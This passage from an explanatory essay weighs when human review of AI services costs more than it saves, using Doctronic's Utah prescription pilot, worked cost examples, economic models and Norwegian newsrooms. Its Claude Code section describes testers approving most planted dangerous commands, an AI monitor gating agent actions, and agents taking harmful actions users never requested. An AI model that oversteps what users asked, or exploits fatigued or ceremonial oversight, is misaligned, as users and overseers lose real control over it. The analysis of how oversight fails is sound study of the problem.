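# When does adding human oversight erase the value of an AI service?

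## What counts as human oversight, and what value can it destroy?

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by at least one person with the authority to change what the system does or the effects it has. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses roughly this definition, in a study where tutors read chats between students and an AI and gave feedback on the AI's answers. The law sometimes requires oversight, mostly where mistakes are dangerous. Often people add it simply because AI systems make mistakes that a person may notice and correct.

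Oversight also depends on people, who need pay and sleep and who read slowly. Many AI services are worth having because they avoid these limits, so requiring a person to check every output can bring those limits back. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that reviewers do worse when they face too many approval requests or have too little time for each. The problem is to work out when checking removes the reason for using the AI, and how much oversight a service can have before that happens.

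In January 2026 the health company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions in Utah, at $4 a renewal. Its pilot agreement would eventually let the AI send renewals to pharmacies without a doctor approving each one. According to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026), the company said the $4 covered the identity check and the retrieval of medical records, which leaves nothing to pay a doctor. A video visit with one of the company's doctors costs $39, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026). Reading a renewal request is quicker than a visit, but if a doctor's time costs $120 an hour (a round number, for illustration), two minutes of reading uses up the whole $4.

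The price a customer pays can hide the cost of oversight for a while. Doctors checked every renewal in the first months, and by July 2026 Doctronic was charging nothing for renewals, so the company was presumably paying for the doctors' time. A start-up can afford that during a small trial, but it would be much harder at the scale Doctronic's founders described to Fortune (2026), tens of thousands of patients in the first year.

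### One request, four kinds of review

Suppose a customer runs out of blood-pressure tablets and asks for a renewal at 9 p.m. on a Friday. The AI confirms her identity and location, fetches her prescription history from a national network, asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and checks for dangerous interactions. It finds no reason to refuse. What happens next depends on the kind of oversight.

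Under full review, a person checks every output before it takes effect. The patient's order waits in a queue until a doctor reads the interview and approves the order, which takes two minutes, and then it goes to the pharmacy. The patient may have her tablets within the hour if a doctor is on duty that evening, but if the doctor comes back at eight on Monday morning, she waits 59 hours for the check.

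Under sampling, people check a randomly chosen share of outputs. The AI sends her order to the pharmacy at once, and a random draw decides whether a doctor ever reads it. With a share of 5%, nineteen customers in twenty never have a reviewer. (A service could also hold the drawn cases until a doctor has read them, in which case one customer in twenty waits.)

An escalation trigger is a rule or score that sends a particular case to a person. If she mentions a worrying new symptom, or if the network holds a more recent prescription with a different dose, the AI stops and passes the case to a doctor. If nothing sets off a trigger, no one reviews the case. How long she waits now depends on her answers and records, and her safety depends on whether the triggers cover whatever might be wrong.

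Asynchronous review happens at a different time from the AI's work. The doctor might read the patient's case on Monday, after she has taken the tablets all weekend, and telephone her if something is wrong. Asynchronous review can also happen before release, as in the Monday queue under full review, where the doctor reads the case long after the AI has finished with it. It can cover every case or only a sample. The gap in time also lets reviewers work through records in batches, which is one reason *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* predicts that this form will become more common.

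Partial review means that people check only some outputs, or check them only after they take effect. Real services mix these kinds of oversight. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which Doctronic and the state signed in October 2025, contains all four. Doctors review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Escalation triggers apply throughout, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

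The literature has other names for these arrangements. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language-model applications, lists review of each output, monitoring, escalation, and the authority to override. These terms describe the person's role in relation to the system, but how much value a customer loses depends more on which outputs the person reads and whether the customer has to wait for the review.

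### What a customer can lose

The obvious value that oversight can destroy is a low price. Each check adds the cost of a person's time to an output, even if nothing was wrong with it.

Human review slows a service mainly through the wait for a free reviewer, which grows with the queue. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fortune that it almost always takes less than 30 minutes to get from the first message to a prescription waiting at the pharmacy, and two minutes of reading would barely change that. He was speaking at the launch, when the agreement still required a doctor to read every renewal, so if the figure also held for those renewals, a well-staffed queue can be quick.

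Human oversight can also make a service less available. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours, defined as 8am to 5pm local time. That is not much more than an even spread would produce, since fifteen of the day's twenty-four hours (63%) fall outside that window. But people evidently do ask at all hours, and reviewers who worked only clinic hours would leave most of them waiting, even if the reviewers worked for free. A company can avoid this by staffing the night, and Doctronic says that its doctors are available around the clock, but customers then pay for the extra staffing through a higher price.

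Full human review is also hard to sustain at high volume. OpenAI also reports that more than 40 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT every day. If each of them asked one question and a reviewer spent one minute on it, the work would take more than 83,000 people working eight-hour days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three options for when reviewers can't keep up, which are to slow the system down, pause its less urgent work or add reviewers. So a service that tries to maintain its volume while people review everything will usually become slower or more expensive.

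More money or staff can't restore the privacy that human oversight removes. Besides renewals, Doctronic runs a health chat that it describes as private, anonymous and free by default. Having a person read the chats makes them less private, however quickly and cheaply that person works. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites scholars who argue that purely automated analysis of personal data does not violate privacy law in the way that human involvement would. It also cites Ryan Calo, who holds that automated decisions can harm privacy too. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets loses little privacy, because she has already proved her identity and a doctor would have read the same facts under the old system.

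Quality differs from the other kinds of value because review exists to improve it. A doctor who stops a wrong prescription renewal improves quality, but a reviewer can also reject a sound renewal or make a harmful edit, which is a change that replaces a correct or better output with a worse one. Review may also remove some of what makes an AI's work good. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page mentions anecdotal reports of benefits from multilingual support and more thorough medical histories. An interview held in Spanish keeps its value under full review only if the reviewer reads Spanish or trusts a translation, and a longer history takes longer to read.

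Oversight can cause one of these losses without causing the others. Unpaid reviewers who work office hours end night-time availability without raising the price, while a well-paid night shift keeps the service available but raises the price. Even one excellent reviewer can defeat the purpose of an anonymous service if its customers wanted nobody to read what they wrote. If an AI summarises a month's invoices and nobody needs the summary until next week, the delay from a check on Thursday hardly matters. It is therefore hard to say anything useful about how much value oversight destroys without knowing what customers wanted from the service.

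This conflict arose in industrial automation long before modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate a process because the computer controls it better than the operator can, and then ask the operator to check the computer, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An operator who must follow the details of the computer's decisions also needs the computer to work at a pace a person can follow, even where that is not the most efficient method.

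### What the reviewer is there to do

A reviewer can do more than catch errors, the only role considered so far. Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine roles for a person in the loop, including correcting the system, acting as a backstop when it fails, giving reasons for a decision, and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. A company or regulator may want oversight of an AI service for at least five purposes: catching errors, measuring the error rate, supplying training data, deterring carelessness, and taking responsibility. The same oversight design can serve some of these purposes well and others badly.

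Catching errors and measuring how often they occur are the easiest to confuse. Imagine 10,000 renewals a month, of which 100 are wrong. Doctors who read a random 5% after release see 500 cases, about five of them wrong. Even if they spot all five, those renewals have already gone to the pharmacy, and the other 95 wrong ones stand. This review is close to useless for catching errors, but it gives a decent estimate of the error rate. Five errors in 500 suggest a rate of about 1%, and the doctors would certainly notice if it jumped to 10%. Good escalation triggers send many of the wrong renewals to a doctor before they do harm, but the doctor then sees mostly unusual cases, and the error rate among those is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. Having doctors read every case after release gives the best measurement available, but it still doesn't stop any wrong renewals from going out.

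A reviewer's verdicts can also help improve the system. Doctronic's doctors judged that the AI had been too cautious in declining some renewals, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Borderline cases are probably more useful for this than routine ones. If so, a team that wants training data should choose different cases from a team that wants a fair estimate of the error rate, and a review programme that serves both purposes will have to compromise.

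Deterrence influences people and companies, and it can work with very few checks. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, state officials verify the key figures in the monthly reports that companies file. Such an audit gives a company a reason to keep honest records, even if it never stops a wrong renewal, provided the company expects auditors to find false figures and expects to face consequences for them.

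A person can be responsible for an AI's decision without checking it. Every AI refill in the Utah pilots goes out under a licensed doctor's name, even when no doctor has read the case, because doctors set the protocol that the AI follows. This gives the patient someone to hold accountable, but it doesn't help catch errors. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division gives up certain disciplinary action against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber, although patients keep their right to sue. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that a reviewer can become the scapegoat when a badly designed arrangement fails for reasons outside the reviewer's control.

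Much of the appeal of full review is that it appears to do all five jobs at once. Whether it does them depends on what the reviewer can do in the time allowed. *LAAF* distinguishes substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off. It warns that review of every output tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control but little of the substance. If a doctor approves prescription renewals without reading them, the record of approvals is complete, but the customer still waits for each one, somebody still pays for the doctor's time, and the wrong renewals still reach the pharmacy.

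## When does checking cost more than it saves?

Paying a reviewer makes sense when the errors they catch would have cost more than the review. That depends on what the work costs with and without AI, how often it goes wrong in each case, what a check costs, how many errors the check catches, and how much harm the missed errors do. An invented example shows how these factors combine.

### Three ways to do one task

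Suppose a person does a task for $20 and gets it wrong 1% of the time. An AI does it for $0.50 and gets it wrong 4% of the time. A reviewer charges $12 to check each AI output and catches 70% of the AI's errors. When the reviewer catches an error, a person redoes the task for $20. Let L be the harm, in dollars, from each uncaught error.

A person working alone costs $20 per task, and one task in a hundred does harm L, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.01L. The unreviewed AI costs $0.50 per task and makes a harmful error in 4% of tasks, so its expected cost is 0.50 + 0.04L. With full review, each output costs $0.50 to produce and $12 to check. The reviewer catches an error in 2.8% of outputs (70% of the 4% that are wrong), and redoing those at $20 each adds an average of $0.56. The reviewer misses errors in another 1.2% of outputs, so the expected cost is 13.06 + 0.012L.

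The cheapest arrangement depends on the harm per error, L. The unreviewed AI and full review cost the same when 0.028L = 12.56, so L is about $449. Full review and the person alone cost the same when 0.002L = 6.94, so L is $3,470. The unreviewed AI is therefore cheapest below about $449, full review between the two values, and the person alone above $3,470.

| Harm per error | Person alone | AI, unreviewed | AI with full review |
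|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $21.00 | $4.50 | $14.26 |
| $1,000 | $30.00 | $40.50 | $25.06 |
| $10,000 | $120.00 | $400.50 | $133.06 |

When an error does $100 of harm, the unreviewed AI saves $16.50 a task compared with a person. Full review uses up $9.76 of that saving, nearly three-fifths, to prevent $2.80 of harm. The reviewed service is still cheaper than a person, but it wouldn't be if the check cost $19 instead of $12. If an error does $1,000 of harm, the AI costs more than a person unless its work is reviewed.

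The lower break-even point is the cost of a redo plus the cost of catching one error, which is the cost of a check divided by the share of outputs in which the check catches an error. Here that is $20 + $12/0.028, or about $449. The reviewer reads about 36 outputs to catch one error, which costs $429, and fixing it costs another $20. Checking saves money if the error would have done more than $449 of harm.

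A better AI can make review harder to justify. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the reviewer has to read about 143 outputs to catch one error, and the lower break-even point rises to about $1,734. The person alone is then never the cheapest choice, since the AI is just as accurate and far cheaper. Review is also hard to justify when the AI is much worse. At a 20% error rate, the reviewer finds many errors but misses so many that full review is never the cheapest choice. The unreviewed AI is cheapest below about $103, and the person alone is cheapest above it.

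*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to an experiment in which consultants attempted a task that the experimenters had chosen to be beyond GPT-4, a model from 2023. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the extra errors (0.245 per task) gives a break-even point of about 47 minutes per error. The AI was therefore worth using only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer using less than 47 minutes of a consultant's time. That is longer than the whole task took without AI, but few clients would have errors that take so little time to fix.

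### What moves the break-even points

The example assumes that every error does the same harm, that the reviewer is as likely to catch a serious error as a trivial one, and that every check costs the same. It leaves out the fixed cost of setting up the AI or training reviewers. Because it uses averages, it understates the value of checking for a firm that one very large loss would ruin. It also counts harm to outsiders in full, although the firm may not pay for that harm. Finally, it compares only checking every output with checking none, but a service could send just the riskiest outputs to a person.

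The upper break-even point is much more sensitive to the assumed numbers than the lower one, because it depends on the small gap between the reviewed AI's 1.2% error rate and the person's 1%. With a catch rate of 65%, the lower point rises only from $449 to $482, while the upper one falls by half, from $3,470 to $1,745. With a catch rate of 75%, the upper point disappears, because the reviewed AI is then exactly as accurate as the person and costs less. These figures assume that redone work is perfect. If the person who redoes the tasks gets 1% of them wrong, the upper point drops from $3,470 to about $3,040.

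If reviewers catch less than about 48% of errors, full review is never the cheapest arrangement, however large the harm. The AI without review is cheapest when the harm is up to $650, and a person working alone is cheapest above that. The case for full review therefore depends heavily on what share of errors real reviewers catch.

Even rare harmful edits can do significant damage, because a reviewer sees far more correct outputs than wrong ones. If the reviewer spoils 0.5% of the correct outputs, the range in which full review is cheapest shrinks from $449–$3,470 to about $541–$1,021. At 1%, the range disappears. At about 2.9%, the reviewer introduces as many errors as they remove, so the firm pays $12 per review without reducing the number of errors. A reviewer who rejects correct outputs and orders a redo does less damage. Doing this to 5% of correct outputs adds $0.96 to the average cost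 and narrows the original range only to about $483–$2,990.

Delay also reduces the value of review. If waiting for a reviewer costs the customer $5, the lower break-even point rises to about $627, so the unreviewed AI is best for a wider range of tasks. The upper point stays at $3,470 if the customer would wait just as long for a person to do the whole task. It falls to $970 if the person alone would be quicker than the AI and the review queue together, and so avoid the $5 cost.

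*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) does a similar calculation for payment fraud, but starts from full review and estimates what a company gains by automating some of the decisions. The company saves the cost of the reviews it drops, and gains when the AI blocks fraud that a reviewer would have missed. It loses money when the AI approves fraud that a reviewer would have caught, and when the AI blocks a legitimate payment. This method is sensible because it compares the AI with the reviewers a company really has. However, the formula leaves out legitimate payments that reviewers wrongly block, so it probably overstates the value of full review.

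### The reviewer's own calculation

So far we have assumed that when the firm pays $12 for a check, the check gets done. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and then how hard to check the AI's output. As in the running example, the costs are the AI's fee, the effort of checking, and the cost of redoing whatever the check catches. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. A common form for the catch rate is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the worker's effort and α is the worker's skill at checking.

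The reviewer weighs that effort against their own loss from an error, which is usually smaller than the employer's. In the running example, suppose an error costs the firm $2,000, while the reviewer's loss, in embarrassment or a bad appraisal, is equivalent to only $200. At that level of harm, full review is the firm's cheapest option, at about $37 a task. But a careful check takes $12 worth of effort and saves the reviewer only $5.60 on average (0.028 × $200), so a reviewer who thinks this way will approve the output unread. The firm then pays for the AI, the reviewer and all of the AI's errors, a total of $92.50 a task. That is more than the cost of using the AI with no reviewer ($80.50) and more than twice the cost of a person working alone ($40).

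Software has the same problem. A reviewer who reads every changed branch of a program, works out what it should do and runs the tests spends far more effort than one who clicks "approve". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that this difference makes shallow review rational, even for someone who means to be careful, if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It also describes an experiment in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

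In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The payoff from delegating rises in a straight line with the amount delegated, so the worker delegates everything or nothing, and a tiny change in skill can switch the worker from one option to another.

As a result, a better AI can make the work worse, which is the paper's most surprising finding. Some workers are quick and accurate at a task but poor at checking other people's work. While the AI is mediocre, such a worker does the task by hand. When the AI improves a little but is still less accurate than the worker, it becomes worth the worker's while to hand everything over without checking it. With the paper's default numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Raising the AI's success rate by five points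 improves some workers' results and harms others'.

Huang and colleagues relaxed the model's assumptions one at a time. When they added a cost that grows faster than the amount delegated, some workers delegated only part of their work, and the jump became gradual. Letting tasks vary in difficulty also blurred the boundaries. The suddenness therefore comes largely from assuming that costs rise in proportion to the amount delegated. The conflict between the worker's interests and the employer's remained in every variation, and some variations made it worse. For example, when workers had too little time, they couldn't do the task by hand and found careful checking unattractive, so more of them delegated without checking.

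Some evidence suggests that checking is all-or-nothing, but it comes from AI reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment in which AI models reviewed AI drafts and chose how many things to look up. Almost every review checked nothing or everything, and reviewers switched between the two near the error rate at which checking would break even. When the true error rate was 30% but the experimenter told the reviewer it was 3%, the reviewer looked up less and let more errors through. The prompt implied what errors and lookups cost. Human reviewers rarely have such clear information, so they may not switch as sharply.

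Huang and colleagues also fitted their model to one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings. The clinician took 172.5 seconds per case alone and 116.8 seconds with the AI's output on screen. According to the model, 106.7 of those 116.8 seconds went on checking, or 62% of the time the clinician took alone. This is close to the 60% in the running example, where checking a $20 task costs $12. The model also implies a catch rate of 9.3%, but that figure deserves little weight because it rests on a difference of one case. Of 38 cases, the AI alone got 14 completely right and the clinician with the AI got 15. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of how to use the model rather than a test of it.

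An employer can respond by rewarding reviewers for checking. In the model, a small reward for observable checking effort leads more workers to check and shrinks the range of cases in which AI lowers quality. But time on a page is easier to observe than attention, so a firm could end up paying reviewers to approve work slowly without checking it carefully.

### When AI gets cheaper and checking does not

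The cost of AI work has been falling quickly, but the cost of a reviewer's time has not fallen in the same way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on this difference. For each task, it compares the cost of automating it with a person's wage, and the cost of verifying the result with a verification budget, the most anyone would pay for the check. A firm can safely automate a task if both costs are below these limits. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify make up the paper's "Runaway Risk Zone". AI can't yet do the remaining tasks cheaply, whether or not people could check them.

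In the running example, a check prevents an average of 0.028 errors. Each error would have done L dollars of harm but costs $20 to redo, so the verification budget, the most a check is worth, is 0.028 × (L − 20). That is $2.24 when an error does $100 of harm and $27.44 when it does $1,000. A $12 check therefore costs more than it saves in the first case and much less than it saves in the second.

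As AI gets cheaper, more tasks pass the automation test, but the verification test doesn't get easier, so more AI work ends up in the risky zone. Catalini and colleagues think this will get worse, because people learn to check work by doing it, and AI is taking over the routine tasks that beginners learn from. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". A second AI could check the work cheaply, but they warn that it may share the first one's blind spots.

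One formula for the cost of verification is w × t / S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes for the truth about an outcome to emerge, and S is the expert's experience. More experienced experts check faster but charge more. If wages rise proportionally faster than experience, hiring a more experienced expert makes each check more expensive. For example, if doubling an expert's experience halves the time they need but multiplies their wage by 2.8, each check costs about 40% more.

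The use of t is the most questionable part. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to fail, so the model treats checking the investment as very expensive even if an expert could read the proposal in an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues defend this by saying the expert is responsible for the outcome during all those years. That is a real cost when the expert does carry the risk. But it mixes the cost of a check with the harm from an error, which the running example separates into $12 for the check and L for the harm. A doctor spends two minutes reading a prescription renewal whether a mistake would show up tomorrow or next year. A long wait to find out whether a decision was right does make it harder to learn whether reviewers are any good, but that is a reason to expect a low catch rate, not necessarily an expensive check.

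The theory also treats unverified work as contributing nothing to useful output. This is too pessimistic for low-stakes tasks such as suggesting films or drafting birthday messages, where the output is worth having even if nobody verifies every item. In the running example, the unreviewed AI is right 96% of the time and is the best choice whenever an error does less than $449 of harm.

The claim that checking will stay scarce is also partly a matter of definition. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology", but the paper it summarizes allows experience, training and better tools to reduce that time. When a check becomes automatic, as when a software test replaces a person's reading, the paper reclassifies it from verification to ordinary automated work, so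 verification by definition includes only the checking that still needs people. That checking may well remain expensive, but there could be less of it, and a firm deciding how to supervise a particular service should find out how much of the checking a machine can do reliably.

Finally, the core model holds the verification budget fixed as AI improves, but in the running example the budget depends on the AI's error rate, so a more accurate AI lowers the most a check is worth. If AI becomes both cheaper and more accurate, some of the growing amount of unchecked work will not be worth paying to check. The concern is unchecked work in which errors are rare but very harmful.

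### Paying for a better AI instead of a reviewer

A firm can also reduce errors by improving the AI. In the running example, full review lowers the error rate from 4% to 1.2% for $12.56 an output. If the firm can get the same reduction for less with better data or a larger model, it should do that instead. Whether it can depends on volume. A firm with 1,000 tasks a year would spend $12,560 on reviewing and redoing outputs, which wouldn't pay for much engineering, while a firm with a million tasks would spend $12.56 million.

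Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model this choice in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. A firm chooses how accurate to make its AI, and people do whatever the AI leaves undone. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so many firms do best to stop early and keep some staff, which the authors call partial automation. Full automation means the AI alone reaches the accuracy the task requires, which the authors assume is the level people typically achieve.

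In the model, an AI saves human time by removing some of the uncertainty in a task. People remove the rest, in a time proportional to how much remains. Sorting images into 500 categories starts with far more uncertainty than sorting them into two. With a modest amount of training, an AI saves 80% of the labour on the two-category task but only 35% on the 500-category one. With more data, more training and a larger AI model, the savings rise to 91% and 75%.

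Li and colleagues then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, such as inspecting luggage or identifying animals. If each firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay for these tasks, with 8.4% partially automated and 2.4% fully automated. This supports their conclusion that partial automation is often the best long-run choice. But if one system served everyone in the economy who does the same task, full automation would be the best choice for 95.8% of the pay. Li and colleagues treat that case as an upper limit, but firms already rent language models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it would be risky to rely on high development costs to keep people involved.

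The bigger limitation for oversight is that the model doesn't separately account for the effort of checking. It assumes that people can start where the AI stopped. This is reasonable when a radiologist chooses among three possible diagnoses shortlisted by the AI, but it fails when the AI gives one confident answer that is right 96% of the time. Very little uncertainty remains on average, so under the model, people would have very little to do. But a reviewer who doesn't know which 4% of the answers are wrong has to read everything. The supporting evidence comes mainly from psychology experiments on how quickly people choose between options or read words, and these tasks are very different from auditing finished work. The model is therefore a better guide to dividing work between people and AI than to having people check AI.

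### Why a Norwegian newspaper can check everything

In the running example, a check costs 60% as much as doing the task. Some organisations can check for much less. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes newsrooms where people check all of the AI's work and still seem to save time.

At the regional daily Bergens Tidende, reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and an AI writes a short version of each. The reporter checks it, and then an editor does. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor's adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. About one in ten AI versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the AI has missed what the reporter considers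 the main point. As far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

If a typical check takes the reporter one minute and writing takes four, the check costs a quarter as much as the task, or $5 in the running example. If the reporter also catches 90% of errors (a guess, since nobody has measured it), full review would be the cheapest arrangement for any error that does more than about $159 of harm, and having the person do the task alone would never be cheapest.

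The reporter can check the summary quickly because they already know the story. An outsider would first have to find out what a correct summary should contain, which is usually the slow part. The reporter did that work while reporting, and would have done it whether or not the paper used AI. Trattner contrasts this with office work, where the checker often didn't do the original task. In a Workday survey of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, rework used up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved. In a survey by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, employees said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates and concern longer documents, so the comparison with a news summary is loose.

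The Norwegian evidence is also limited. Vold's figures are estimates, and Trattner directs a research centre that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund. The savings are small, perhaps an hour a day across the whole newsroom. If the reporter and the editor each spend two minutes on the check, it can take as long as writing the summary would have, although the editor would presumably also read a summary the reporter wrote. It is unclear how much of the saving comes from the reporter's knowledge. AI makes few serious errors when summarising a finished text, which is a narrow task, and Trattner acknowledges that this could explain part of the result.

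VG, Norway's largest newspaper, saves its journalists some time by having a second AI model check the first model's suggestions before they see them. The first model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks whatever passes, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. If the two models share blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues fear, a person who knows the article could still notice an error that both models missed.

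This arrangement works because the AI does only the last and smallest part of the job. Bergens Tidende does not currently let AI write its reporters' stories. If it did, reporters would no longer know the facts in advance, and would have to call the sources and read the documents before they could judge whether a story was accurate. A doctor who approves a prescription renewal for a stranger already has to learn the facts before judging whether the renewal is right.

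## Do people who review everything catch the errors?

The reviewer in the running example catches 70% of the AI's errors. If that rate falls below about 48%, full review is never the cheapest choice. Experiments with office professionals, software testers and radiologists suggest that real reviewers often catch less than 70%.

### Better models, same finished work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave work tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked without AI, and each of the others used one of 13 language models, assigned at random. The tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts, took 26 minutes on average. Experienced people from the same profession graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if it scored 5 or more.

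For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the graders also marked answers the models produced by themselves. People working alone averaged 3.52. The models' own grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models averaged more than 6. But people who worked with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used.

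People therefore scored higher than the weaker models, whose own answers scored 3.3 to 3.7, and lower than the strongest ones, which scored 5 to 6 on their own. Merali concludes that people can improve AI work only when it is slightly better than their own, and that they make much better work worse, bringing it closer to their own level. These edits cost the participants money, because an unedited answer that scored 6 would have earned the bonus.

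However, the experiment tested more than reviewing, because participants did a task with a chatbot's help instead of checking a finished answer. Some may have asked for help with only part of the work and never seen an answer as good as the one the graders marked. Their lower grades could reflect poor use of the chatbot as well as harmful edits. With only 13 models, the flat trend is also uncertain and could hide some improvement.

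Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%, so people seem to have taken the benefit as speed rather than quality. That can be sensible, since work from a better AI needs less checking. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) work out when checking less becomes a mistake. In their model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews the result. A longer review fixes more failures but leaves time for fewer projects. If the AI fails with probability f and the worker reviews for time t, the project fails with probability f × e^(−t). The worker chooses the t they expect to produce the most successful projects, given how good they believe the AI is.

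Suppose that setting up a project takes four hours and that an hour of review fixes 63% of the AI's failures. In a 40-hour week, a worker without AI completes 5.8 successful projects on average. With an AI that succeeds half the time, a worker who knows its success rate reviews each project for 67 minutes and completes 6.5 successful projects. A worker who thinks the same AI succeeds 80% of the time reviews nothing and starts ten projects, five of which succeed, fewer than without AI. This worker would do better with a weaker AI. If it succeeded only a third of the time and the worker overrated it to the same degree, they would review each project for 50 minutes and complete 5.9 successful projects.

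Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. It arises only when people overrate the AI by enough. People who underrate it review too much, so they still gain from a better AI, but not as much. Experience may not correct these mistakes, because new models arrive every few months and people who override the AI often never learn whether it was right. Qi and Wang assume that review can only help, so their model can't explain why Merali's participants did worse than the strongest AI models. It describes people who check too little, but some of Merali's participants may have changed too much.

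### One dangerous command

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many routine requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

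Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automated check. The agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project, since the user can inspect and reverse the edits later. A separate AI model checks riskier actions, starting with a quick yes or no and reasoning more carefully only if the first answer is to block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the requests to the user resume.

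Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this check with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

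The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of them, or 89%. Only six of the commands that the testers stopped got past auto mode, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain that decline, but not why the testers missed five in six dangerous commands near the start, before they had approved many requests.

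The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to programmers in general. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't destroy their own code or their employer's data, so they had less reason to be careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline is a difference between testers and not a measurement of the same people as they tired. With one command each, we also can't tell whether a few testers were reliably careful or all of them were occasionally careful. Finally, Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making its own product the default.

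Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

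The automated check also misses errors. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic described switching to auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who had been checking every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What a 13.6% catch rate would cost

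If the reviewer in the running example catches 13.6% of the AI's errors instead of 70%, they must read about 184 outputs to catch one error, at a cost of $2,206. The expected cost of full review then becomes 12.61 + 0.035L, where L is the harm per uncaught error. The unreviewed AI is cheaper than full review when an error does less than about $2,226 of harm, and the person alone is cheaper when it does more than about $301. Full review is therefore never the cheapest of the three arrangements. It comes closest when an error does $650 of harm, where it costs about $35 a task and each of the others costs $26.50.

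This is only an illustration, and it overstates the cost of reviewing permission requests. The $12 pays for a careful check, but clicking "approve" takes a few seconds. A poor check can be worth having if it is cheap enough. If a glance costs $0.10 and still catches 13.6% of errors, full review is the cheapest arrangement when an error does between about $38 and $785 of harm.

### What people see when they approve

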